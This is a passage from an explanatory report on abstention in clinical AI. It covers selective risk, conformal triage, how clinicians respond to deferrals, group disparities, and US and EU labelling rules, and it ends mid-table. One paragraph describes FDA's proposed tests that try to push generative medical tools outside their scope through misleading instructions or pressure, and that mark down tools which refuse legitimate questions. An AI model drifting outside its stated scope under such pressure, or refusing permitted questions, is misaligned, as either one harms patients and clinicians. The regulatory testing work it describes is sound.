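Abstention based on confidence needs a threshold τ. The software gives its answer ŷ(x) if its confidence c(x) is at least τ, and otherwise leaves the case to a clinician. Two numbers describe how well a given threshold works:

- Coverage = P(c(x) ≥ τ), the share of cases that the software answers.
- Selective risk = P(ŷ(x) ≠ y | c(x) ≥ τ), the error rate among the cases it answers.

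*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definitions but reports selective accuracy, which is 1 minus selective risk.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays, and its errors are more common where its confidence is lower.

| Model's confidence | X-rays | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 12 | 2% |
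| 80% to 95% | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Below 80% | 150 | 45 | 30% |

Raising the threshold lowers both coverage and selective risk.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Left to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.2% (82 of 1,000) | 0 |
| 80% | 85% | 4.4% (37 of 850) | 150 |
| 95% | 60% | 2.0% (12 of 600) | 400 |

Selective risk does not count errors on patients whose results are withheld. If a radiologist working alone gets 10% of the withheld X-rays wrong, the 80% threshold replaces 45 software errors with 15 human ones, and total errors fall from 82 to 52. Moving to the 95% threshold more than halves the software's selective risk, but it replaces another 25 software errors with 25 human ones, so the total stays at 52 and the radiologist has 250 more X-rays to read.

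A human error rate of 10% may also be too optimistic for the hardest cases, because images that are difficult for a model are often difficult for people. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked volunteers whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The volunteers were right on 66.3% of the images a model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified.

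### Conformal triage

Conformal triage sets the thresholds using a hospital's own data and attaches a statistical guarantee to them. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (2024), applied it to a model that scores head CT scans for bleeding and other serious abnormalities. It works like this:

1. Staff collect a calibration set of scans that represent the hospital's patients and have known answers.
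2. For each possible upper cut-off, the algorithm finds the share of higher-scoring calibration scans that are actually normal. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for that share, to allow for luck in a small sample.
3. It picks the lowest cut-off at which this limit stays within the error rate the hospital allows, both there and at every higher cut-off.
4. It picks a lower cut-off in the same way, using the abnormal scans among those with low scores.
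5. A new scan above the upper cut-off is high-risk and one below the lower cut-off is low-risk. Anything in between is uncertain, and the software makes no prediction.

The hospital can therefore demand, for example, that at least 90% of high-risk scans are abnormal and at least 95% of low-risk scans are normal. Strict demands need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the high-risk group is normal, the algorithm needs at least 59 calibration scans above the cut-off with no errors, or 93 with one error. Collecting that many can take a long time where disease is rare.

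On scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, a single cut-off produced 233 false alarms, 45% of the scans it flagged. Conformal triage reduced this to 8, or 5% of the scans it flagged as high-risk, and left 14% of all scans in an uncertain group with no prediction. These percentages imply that the single cut-off flagged about 285 real abnormalities and conformal triage only about 150. Conformal triage put the rest in the uncertain or low-risk group, so a hospital that read the high-risk group first would need to read the uncertain group quickly too.

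### When new patients differ from the calibration set

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration patients and the new patients together would make no statistical difference. If a hospital calibrates on adults and then scans children, the guarantee doesn't apply to the children. Adding a few children to the calibration set doesn't solve this, because the guarantee is an average over all patients, so errors can still be frequent in a small group.

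A change in how common the disease is can also break the guarantee. Suppose the AI puts 60% of healthy patients and 10% of sick patients in the low-risk group. If 200 of 1,000 patients are sick, the group has 480 healthy patients and 20 sick ones, so 4% are sick. If 400 of 1,000 are sick, the group has 360 healthy patients and 40 sick ones, so 10% are sick, which breaks a guarantee that at least 95% of the group is healthy.

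Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the guarantee fail within a single hospital. They set the cut-offs using scans with labels extracted from radiology reports, then tested them on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. They aimed for 95% of the low-risk group to be normal, but only 87% to 94% was, depending on how they converted the model's output into a score. They explain that the neuroradiologist was less likely to miss abnormalities, so the calibration set had too many scans labelled normal.

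A guarantee can also hold on average and still fail the patients who matter most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tested models that predict whether a patient with lung cancer will die within two years. Their version of triage uses prediction sets, which list the outcomes that remain plausible for a patient. If the set contains only survival, the software releases the patient without review. Every other patient goes to a clinician. The guarantee is that at least 90% of the sets contain the true outcome. (Papers on conformal prediction call this share "coverage" too, but it is different from the share of cases answered.)

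The researchers applied the models to a second group of patients with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 died. One model at first sent every patient to review. After an adjustment for the lower death rate, it sent only 42.5%, and 91.0% of its prediction sets still contained the true outcome. But 39% of the patients who went on to die were not sent to review.

The guarantee allows this because all the errors can fall on the smaller group. If a share π of patients die and up to a share α of sets may be wrong, the guaranteed share of correct sets among those who die is only

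1 − α/π = 1 − 0.10/0.228 = 56%.

Calibrating separately on patients who died reduced the share released to 1.7%, but the software then sent 95.6% of all patients to review. The method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set to rule out death for any patient at the 90% level, but the 31 calibration patients included about seven on average. These figures come from repeated random splits of one small group, so they illustrate how the failure can happen but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

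Software can also meet such a target without being much use, because a set that lists both possible outcomes always contains the true one. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), close to 90% of the sets contained the true outcome, but 72.7% of them listed both.

Even separate calibration for each patient group may not carry over to a new hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used intensive care records from 82 hospitals to predict deaths, calibrating separately for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. With the test hospitals pooled, this reduced the worse-served group's average distance from the 90% target from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for one of the three models. Within individual hospitals, the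 improvement was smaller for all three models, and one did worse than it had without separate calibration. Pooling can hide such problems because 85% at one hospital and 95% at another average to 90%.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) describes a way to limit the error rate specifically among patients for whom the software gives an answer. When the lab used it to predict a gene mutation in brain tumours, 4.6% of the positive calls were wrong, within the 5% limit. Standard conformal prediction had an error rate of 9.6%. But the method also needs labelled data from the place where the hospital will use the model, and these data are usually missing for an untested group.

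### Clinicians' decisions after the model defers

Researchers usually evaluate abstention by simulation. They collect the model's answers and the decisions clinicians made without AI on the same cases. They then use the model's answer for cases it would have answered and the clinician's decision for the rest. This assumes that clinicians who know the model has withheld its answer will decide as if there were no model.

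*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, which is usually treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

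The experiment went as follows:

1. Each clinician diagnosed and treated three patients without AI.
2. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups and gave each clinician six more patients. An AI model had scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions.
3. One group, of 125 clinicians, saw every score.
4. The other group, of 134, saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of 28 of the model's 135 scores. About 90% of these 28 were wrong. The other scores stayed on the screen.

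Three of each clinician's six AI-assisted cases included at least one of the 28 scores. Before starting these cases, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

The table shows results, with 95% confidence intervals, for the conditions with those 28 scores. A missed treatment is one the patient needed but the clinician did not choose.

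| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Missed treatments | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |

Wrong scores clearly harmed treatment decisions. Withholding them prevented nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 55% with scores withheld, which is not a statistically significant difference, but the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. A simulation would have predicted no rise, because it would assume that clinicians do as well after a score is withheld as they do without AI. The 10% human error rate in the example of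 1,000 X-rays rests on the same assumption.

The results for diagnosis are more favourable to abstention. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was almost the same with withheld scores as without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check beforehand. Others may have focused on the conditions that still had a score, because these came to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, a clinician may treat only the pneumonia.

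Bondi and colleagues also found that people behave differently when they know a model has deferred, but in their experiment knowing this improved accuracy. They showed 198 volunteers 80 wildlife photographs that a model had deferred on. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when the volunteers were told that the model had deferred but not shown its answer. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder. Each photograph needed only one answer, so there were no other scores on display to distract from the missing one. The two experiments suggest that the effect of a deferral depends on the task and the display, and that a simulation could be wrong in either direction.

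The clinical study has several limits. The clinicians answered an online survey, with no real patient at risk. They always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. A real detector would let some wrong scores through and withhold more of the correct ones. Clinicians might react similarly to a deferral, but the overall benefit would probably be smaller.

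Experience with decision support tools may matter as well. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so experience with these tools may not be the cause.

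For an out-of-scope patient, software would usually withhold every output instead of one in three. An adult tool given a child's X-ray would show no scores at all, so no visible score could draw attention away from the withheld ones. Clinicians might still read a missing result as good news, especially if the software normally displays something only when it finds a problem.

### Groups that lose the result more often

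Software that abstains more often for some groups may protect them from bad results or deny them a useful tool. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) stresses the second possibility, using credit decisions as its example. Under-represented groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions, so abstention sends them to unaided human decision-makers more often, while other people get the speed and consistency of AI assistance. The paper also argues that an uncertain prediction can still improve a borderline decision.

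Withholding uncertain results protects a group only if the model's confidence is low when its answers for that group are wrong. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, found that this condition can fail. Their model rated breast density on about 108,000 mammograms. Its agreement with radiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.647 for white patients and 0.573 for Hispanic patients, but its average uncertainty by the softmax measure was almost the same for both groups (0.287 and 0.285). Withholding results above a threshold on that measure would therefore do little to protect Hispanic patients.

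When the researchers excluded the most uncertain quarter of cases, overall agreement rose from 0.646 to 0.682, but the gap between racial groups widened under all four uncertainty measures. The gap between scanner types narrowed under one measure and widened under the other three. A manufacturer who looked only at overall agreement would have seen little reason to prefer one measure to another.

Abstention can raise the error rate for a group, as Jones and colleagues explain with chest X-rays. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to drain it, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, many of whom are still undiagnosed and untreated. Suppose the model wrongly clears 40 of 100 such patients. Because it treats the missing tube as evidence of a healthy lung, it has high confidence in 25 of the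 40 wrong answers but only 20 of the 60 right ones. If it abstains on the rest, 25 of its 45 remaining answers are wrong, and its error rate for this group rises from 40% to 56%.

In their experiments, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited less or not at all. That group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell on the chest X-rays, and it fell steadily on a set of celebrity photographs. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) reported a similar pattern in predictions of medical expenses. Answering fewer cases improved the results for women, who were the majority in the data, and made them worse for men.

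One remedy is to make the model about equally accurate for every group before it abstains on any cases. When Jones and colleagues used a training method designed to do this, abstention improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires training data with group labels, which many medical datasets lack.

However, accuracy that is equal across patient groups may not stay equal once the software withholds uncertain results. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, compared how accurately models classify skin lesions in patients under 60 and in older patients. With the ordinary model, removing uncertain cases narrowed the accuracy gap between the age groups. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups started with a smaller gap, but removing uncertain cases widened it. Testing fairness on all cases can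 therefore be misleading when the software answers only some of them.

Manufacturers could also aim for equal abstention rates across patient groups. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), some algorithms balance abstention this way, but researchers typically check fairness only for broad groups and can overlook smaller ones. Equal rates are a doubtful goal when a model is worse for some patients. If an adult model makes many more errors in infants than in teenagers, abstaining equally often for both would give the infants more wrong results.

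Giving every group the same statistical guarantee can backfire too. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people prediction sets to help them make decisions. Sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased disparities in those decisions, compared with sets that met the target only on average. A likely reason is that the software has to list more possible answers for groups it handles badly, and longer lists are less helpful. The researchers recommend making the sets equally long for every group instead.

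Whether abstention helps a group on balance depends on how often the model is wrong for its members and how well clinicians do without the model. The respiratory failure study allows a rough estimate. Withholding wrong scores raised treatment accuracy from 50% to 55%. Showing scores that were mostly right raised accuracy from 76% without AI to 81%, so withholding them would lower accuracy by at least 5 percentage points if clinicians did no better than they did without AI. On these figures, withholding every score for a group would improve accuracy only if the model was wrong about half the time or more.

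If clinicians who saw a deferral did as well as clinicians working without AI, withholding wrong scores would gain 12 points and the break-even error rate would be about 29%. The difference between the two estimates shows how much clinicians' reaction to a deferral matters. Both estimates are crude because they combine results from different cases and treat a missed treatment as no worse than an unnecessary one. They also assume that a clinician is available to take over, which was not always true in the Thai eye clinics.

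Nobody knows the model's error rate for an untested group, so a hospital cannot tell whether that rate is above or below the break-even point. The hospital can test the model on past patients. It can also run the model on new patients with the results hidden, then start showing them for the ages at which they prove reliable. If the model never runs on children, the hospital gets no evidence of how reliable it is for them, and the model can stay restricted to adults even if it would have worked well for teenagers.

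## What labels must say and what they leave out

A restriction such as "adults only" appears in a device's labelling. In the United States, the required contents of the labelling vary by device type. FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are in class II, the moderate-risk class. For many types of class II device, FDA has written "special controls", which list the tests, documents and label contents required for every product of that type.

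### Special controls for radiology software

Section 892.2080 of the federal regulations covers software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. The manufacturer must describe "the patient population for which the device is indicated for use". It must also discuss situations in which the device "may fail" or perform worse than expected, such as "poor image quality for certain subpopulations". The label must also list compatible scanners and summarise the test results, with confidence intervals.

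The sections for other radiology software are similar but differ on which patients the label must describe and which subgroup results it must summarise.

| What the software does | Section | Patients the label must describe | Examples given for subgroup results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | 892.2080 | Those the device is indicated for | Lesion and organ characteristics, disease stage, equipment |
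| Marks possible abnormalities | 892.2070 | Those the device is indicated for | The same |
| Assesses lesions that may be cancer | 892.2060 | Those the device is indicated for | The same |
| Finds and characterises fractures, lesions and other disease | 892.2090 | Those the device is indicated for | Anatomy, demographics, medical history, user experience, equipment |
| Takes measurements and has a pre-agreed plan for updates | 892.2055 | Those the device was validated on | None, but the label must include the demographics of the test data |

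None of these sections explicitly requires an age range, and three don't include age or demographics in their examples. FDA can still ask for results by age when it reviews a product, because the examples are not a complete list.

Manufacturers have to list the situations in which a device may fail, but only "as applicable". A company that has never tested its software on infants has no results showing that it fails on them, and may conclude that it has nothing to warn about. A competitor that tested on infants and found a problem would have to print a warning, so the better-tested product could have the more alarming label.

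For some software, FDA's special controls don't list what the label must say. FDA clears many organ-outlining programs as "image management and processing" systems, and the special controls for that type mention only technical standards such as DICOM. The manufacturer must still meet the general requirement that labelling enable a licensed practitioner to use the device safely for its intended purpose.

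### Indicated for a patient, or validated on one

The wording of section 892.2055 matters for patients who are within a tool's intended use but outside its tested population. Suppose a company tests a program only on adults and sells it for patients aged 2 and over. Under the older wording, the label has to describe patients aged 2 and over. The older sections also require a summary of the data, where a careful reader might find that only adults were tested. Section 892.2055 requires the company to describe the adults it tested.

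Measurement software with a predetermined change control plan, a set of future changes that FDA authorises in advance, can change after a hospital buys it. Its label must therefore include a version history and current performance figures, and explain how users will hear about changes. These requirements apply only to measurement software with such a plan. FDA first set them in February 2023 for a program from Caption Health that measures ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) added them to the regulations in June 2026.

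The order also lists the software's risks and the measures against them. For inaccurate results, FDA relies on testing and labelling. It does not require the software to check whether a patient resembles those it was validated on, so a hospital could have an accurate description of the tested population and still use the software on patients outside it.

### FDA's draft guidance and its example model card

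FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives much more detailed advice for all AI devices. FDA recommends that labels give the sources of the training and test data, the number of patients and their demographics, and results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment. FDA also wants manufacturers to disclose limitations too minor for a formal warning, such as training data with only a few cases of a rare form of the disease.

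The draft also describes how input checks can make a product look more accurate than it is. In FDA's example, two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. The stricter app gets better test results, partly because some of the photographs it rejects are good images of difficult cases.

Suppose an app checks photographs of 100 patients who have a disease. It rejects 20 of the photographs and detects the disease in 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 90% if the manufacturer ignores the rejected photographs and 72% if it counts them all as misses. FDA recommends that manufacturers do the second, worst-case calculation during testing. But the rejection rate isn't in FDA's list of recommended label contents, so a hospital might see the 90% and not know how many patients got no result.

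FDA suggests using a model card to present the main facts, but does not require one or prescribe a format. Its completed example describes a fictional program that screens for "Disease X" using a 10-second ECG. The program is for patients over 22, and the fictional company tested it on 25,000 patients from five US health systems. Sensitivity was 84% and specificity was 83%.

In the example, the test excluded patients with pacemakers, but the indications for use don't. A 60-year-old with a pacemaker is therefore within the intended use but outside the tested population. The card discloses this only in the study's list of exclusion criteria, and a busy cardiologist could easily stop reading after the indications.

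The card's note on younger patients is also easy to miss because it is under "Risk Management", several headings below the indications. Only 10% of the participants were under 40, so the program's performance in that group may not be "fully characterized". The results by age and race are in tables outside the card, so a hospital that copied only the card into its records would not have them there. Even the tables put everyone under 40 in one group, so they show little about how the program performs for patients in their twenties.

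The card lists use in "an unsupported patient population" as a risk, and lists clinical and software testing, human factors testing and labelling as controls. The program checks the ECG's quality and shows an error message if it is inadequate, but the example describes no check on the patient's age. The age limit therefore relies on information for safety, such as labelling, which ISO 14971 ranks as the weakest type of control.

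In other respects the example is better than many real labels. It explains in plain language that among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the program correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136. It also states the assumed disease frequency, which readers need if the disease is more or less common among their own patients. At a clinic where only 50 in 1,000 patients have Disease X, the same program would correctly flag 42 and wrongly flag about 162, so about one in five positive results would be right.

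The card also describes how a hospital can test the program locally, either for a month before full use or on past patients. The software then recalculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital and the manufacturer if the result falls outside the expected range.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. FDA had put it in the lower-priority group on an earlier list. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the American Medical Association (AMA) praised the labelling advice and urged FDA to finish the guidance. The final version would still be advice, so manufacturers could meet the legal requirements in other ways.

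### Prediction tools inside patient-record systems

Some clinical software has no device label because US law doesn't treat it as a device. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 21st Century Cures Act excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device. One condition for this exclusion is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

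A separate federal rule covers many of the prediction tools that come with electronic patient records, whether or not they are medical devices. Since the start of 2025, vendors of federally certified record systems have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its training data and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. One group of attributes, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers the tasks, situations and populations for which the developer advises against using the tool, along with its known risks and limitations.

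This comes closer to an out-of-scope warning than anything in the radiology rules. But it requires disclosure rather than testing, so a vendor with no results from outside hospitals can mark that entry as unavailable. The information may also be several clicks away from the risk score a nurse sees.

In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source attributes as part of a broad cut in its rules for record systems. The attributes stay in force until a final rule removes them. Without them, a vendor could supply a fall-risk score with no standard entry saying which patients it should not be used on, and a hospital that wanted this information would have to ask for it in the contract.

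### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, although some older products can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028. The regulation requires the instructions for use to specify the device's indications, contraindications, patient target groups and intended users. They must also include warnings, performance characteristics and limitations of use. An age limit therefore belongs in the instructions, but the regulation doesn't specifically require accuracy figures for each age group.

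The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Using an adult chest X-ray tool on a child is easy to foresee, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving it out. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include information about the training and test data and give performance for specific groups on which the system is meant to be used, so a tool for adults would not need accuracy figures for children.

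The Act also requires hospitals to take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, and to make sure that the input data they control are relevant to the system's intended purpose. A hospital whose routing rule sends children's scans to an adults-only tool could breach both duties.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply them to AI in such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where the requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

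### Off-label use in the United States

US law has no general duty like the one in the AI Act. The device law expressly does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition in a patient. A radiologist may therefore lawfully run an adults-only program on a child's scan. The label indicates that FDA has not authorised this use, but the label does not forbid the use.

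This freedom is reasonable because a ban would often leave doctors who treat children with no tool to use. A doctor who knows the patient may also have good reason to think a tool will work, for example in a 17-year-old with an adult's build.

That justification depends on someone making a decision. A doctor who prescribes an adult drug to a child has chosen that drug for that patient. When scans are routed automatically, a child's scan may go through software intended for adults without anyone considering whether it should.

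A manufacturer may not promote its product for an unauthorised use, but under FDA's regulations, the manufacturer's knowledge that clinicians use a device off label does not by itself change the device's intended use. A company that sees hundreds of children's scans a month in its logs can therefore keep selling the tool for adults without testing it in children. FDA can remind clinicians of a product's limits, as it did in a 2022 letter about stroke software, but it doesn't regulate how they practise medicine.

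A clinician who uses an AI tool outside its label may face a malpractice claim if the patient is harmed. Off-label use is not negligent in itself. The usual test is whether the clinician acted as a competent colleague would have, and the label can be evidence of what the clinician should have known.

### What surveys of real labels have found

Surveys differ on how many of FDA's authorised AI devices have labelling for children. One found 42 devices (4.4%), and another found 149 of 876 (17%).

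Growth in the number of devices cannot explain the gap. If 42 devices are 4.4% of the total, that survey covered about 950 devices, so the larger survey found far fewer. The likely reason is that the surveys defined paediatric labelling differently, which they could do in several ways:

- **Children only, or children included.** BoneView is for wrists from the age of 2 but for hips only over the age of 21. A count of devices made specifically for children would leave it out.
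- **Explicit or implied.** A label might mention children, or it might cover "patients of all ages".
- **The upper age limit.** For devices, FDA counts patients as paediatric until their 22nd birthday. A tool for patients aged 18 and over therefore includes some paediatric patients, although most people would call it an adult tool.

By either count, more devices state no age than are labelled for children. If the share stating no age were nearly 60% of the 876 devices, as Laborie and colleagues report, about 520 would state no age, 149 would be labelled for children, and only about 200 would be explicitly limited to adults. A hospital could set an age filter for those 200 directly from the label. For the 520, it would have to choose a limit itself or ask the manufacturer.

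When a label doesn't give an age range, it is also harder to tell on-label from off-label use. If a product is indicated for "patients undergoing chest CT", a five-year-old having a chest CT appears to be within its intended use. The company may have intended it only for adults, but a clinician can't tell this from the wording.

A paediatric label is weak evidence that a device was tested on children. Of the 149 devices labelled for children, only 50 have information on whether their validation data included children. Data for 28 of these did, while data for the other 22 (44%) came from adults only. Because nothing is known about the remaining 99, the true share of devices validated with data from children could be anywhere from 19% to 85%. Even data that "included children" could come from a study of adults with a few teenagers in it.

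These surveys rely largely on FDA's public records, which are often brief summaries. The full instructions that come with a product may contain an age limit or test results that the summary omits, so the figures probably overstate how often manufacturers leave out this information. But a hospital comparing products before buying one may have only the public summaries, unless it asks each company for the full instructions.

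### Generative tools and open-ended questions

A bone-age program takes a hand X-ray and returns a number, so its manufacturer can describe its scope in a sentence. The scope of generative AI is harder to describe because it can respond to almost any question. A clinician using a tool intended for adults might ask about a child's antibiotic dose without mentioning the child's age, and there may be no image header the software can use to check it. A conversation can also start within the intended use and move outside it.

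In August 2026, FDA asked for public comments on this kind of software in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail. Innolitics is enthusiastic about some of the paper's ideas, but it sells help with FDA applications and has campaigned for those ideas.

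FDA reasons that nobody can test a tool with open-ended inputs on every question, just as nobody tests a doctor on every possible case. It therefore suggests testing a sample of skills, as examiners do with doctors, and then checking the tool in more realistic conditions. How much testing a tool needs would depend on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be.

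One of the ten suggested groups of tests checks whether the tool stays within its scope. Testers would try to lead it outside its intended use with misleading instructions, emotional pressure or long conversations. A tool that refuses too many legitimate questions would also do badly. Another group of tests checks performance across patient populations, including people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

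Testing scope in this way treats it as part of how the software behaves, not just as a statement on the label. Similarly, adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not move a tool that tells a patient how to change an insulin dose into a lower FDA risk category.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that manufacturers normally derive a test's pass mark from the product's written requirements, but FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for generative tools. This omission is a particular problem for scope, because if a company cannot specify which questions its tool is meant to answer, testers have no clear basis for deciding when it has gone outside its scope.

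One solution is to use AI for the conversation and fixed rules for the medical decision. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as this kind of product, with a "deterministic protocol" behind a conversational interface. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The two sources may differ on whether a product like UpDoc counts as a generative AI device.

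Many generative tools depend on a model from another company, and that company can change the model without involving the device manufacturer. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send the agency information about training data, known failures in healthcare and results for different patient groups. FDA would keep these files confidential. Its reviewers would then know more about a model's weaknesses, but hospitals would learn of them only if the device manufacturer put them in the label.

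A general-purpose chatbot may have no medical label. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, notes that FDA does not explain which generative tools count as devices.

### Who should answer for misuse

The FDA received more than 500 comments with a wide range of views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and other care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. These groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools they make.

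The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, represents a broader set of interests. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports judging risk by a tool's independence and the consequences of its errors. It warns that badly designed rules could delay access and discourage investment, and it wants "clinician oversight" to be central to the rules. Greater reliance on clinicians to catch errors makes it harder for a regulator to place all the responsibility on developers.

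The same disagreement came up in earlier consultations. When FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive. The industry group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative AI, whereas the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). FDA's own advisers debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable, and some questioned whether FDA should get involved, according to RAPS.

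Doctors can reasonably argue that they cannot test a model on thousands of patients or see that a supplier has changed it overnight, and developers that they cannot control which patients a hospital uses the tool on. According to Covington, FDA holds that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even when it is built on another company's model. This settles who does the testing, but not who is liable when a clinician uses the product on a patient outside its stated scope.

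Developers could be responsible for a tool's performance without being responsible for its misuse. A company could guarantee its tool's accuracy in adults, print "not for use in children" on the label and still sell software that answers questions about children. The narrower the stated scope, the more errors would count as the clinician's misuse. This strategy would be harder if the company had to show, in a required test, that its software declines the questions its label excludes.

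## Warnings shown on the screen, and experiments on their effect

Some software also states its limits on the screen, as BoneView does with the caution below its images. In experiments, messages about the specific case have helped more consistently than general reminders that AI can be wrong, but most participants were lay people doing artificial tasks.

### The parts of a warning

The designer of a warning has to decide what triggers it, whether it appears before or after the result, whether it interrupts the clinician, whether it includes a reason, and what the clinician should do in response.

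The trigger determines how often clinicians see the warning. If 4 of every 100 scans at a hospital are of children, a warning about children printed under every result appears 100 times but applies to only 4 scans. A warning triggered by the patient's age appears only on those 4, provided the recorded birth dates are correct. A warning triggered by a statistical detector also appears when the detector raises a false alarm.

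How often a warning appears matters more if it interrupts the clinician. If responding takes ten seconds, 4 interruptions a day take 40 seconds and 100 take about 17 minutes.

If the warning appears before the result, the clinician can look at the scan without having seen the software's answer. If it appears afterwards, the clinician has to discount an answer they already know. Including a reason in the warning helps the clinician judge whether it matters for this patient. "Not tested in patients under 18" is a much weaker objection for a 17-year-old with an adult's build than for a baby, while "use with caution" gives no reason at all. The instruction in a warning can be as vague as "confirm all findings" or as specific as "read this image without the AI result".

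Experiments don't always separate the effect of a warning's timing from the effect of its explanation. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* compared two warnings about a misleading AI-written article. One came before the article and explained why AI can mislead, while the other came afterwards and mentioned only that AI can make mistakes. Any difference in their effects could come from the timing or from the explanation.

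### One infant's X-ray with four different messages

Suppose an emergency department doctor orders a chest X-ray for a nine-month-old girl with a cough. The hospital's routing rule sends the X-ray to a tool tested only on adults, which gives a score of 91% for an enlarged heart, although her heart is normal for her age.

| Form | What the doctor sees | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "Enlarged heart: 91%. AI results may contain errors. Confirm all findings." | With every result |
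| Patient-specific message | "This patient is 9 months old. This software was not tested in patients under 18. Enlarged heart: 91%." | With results for patients under 18 |
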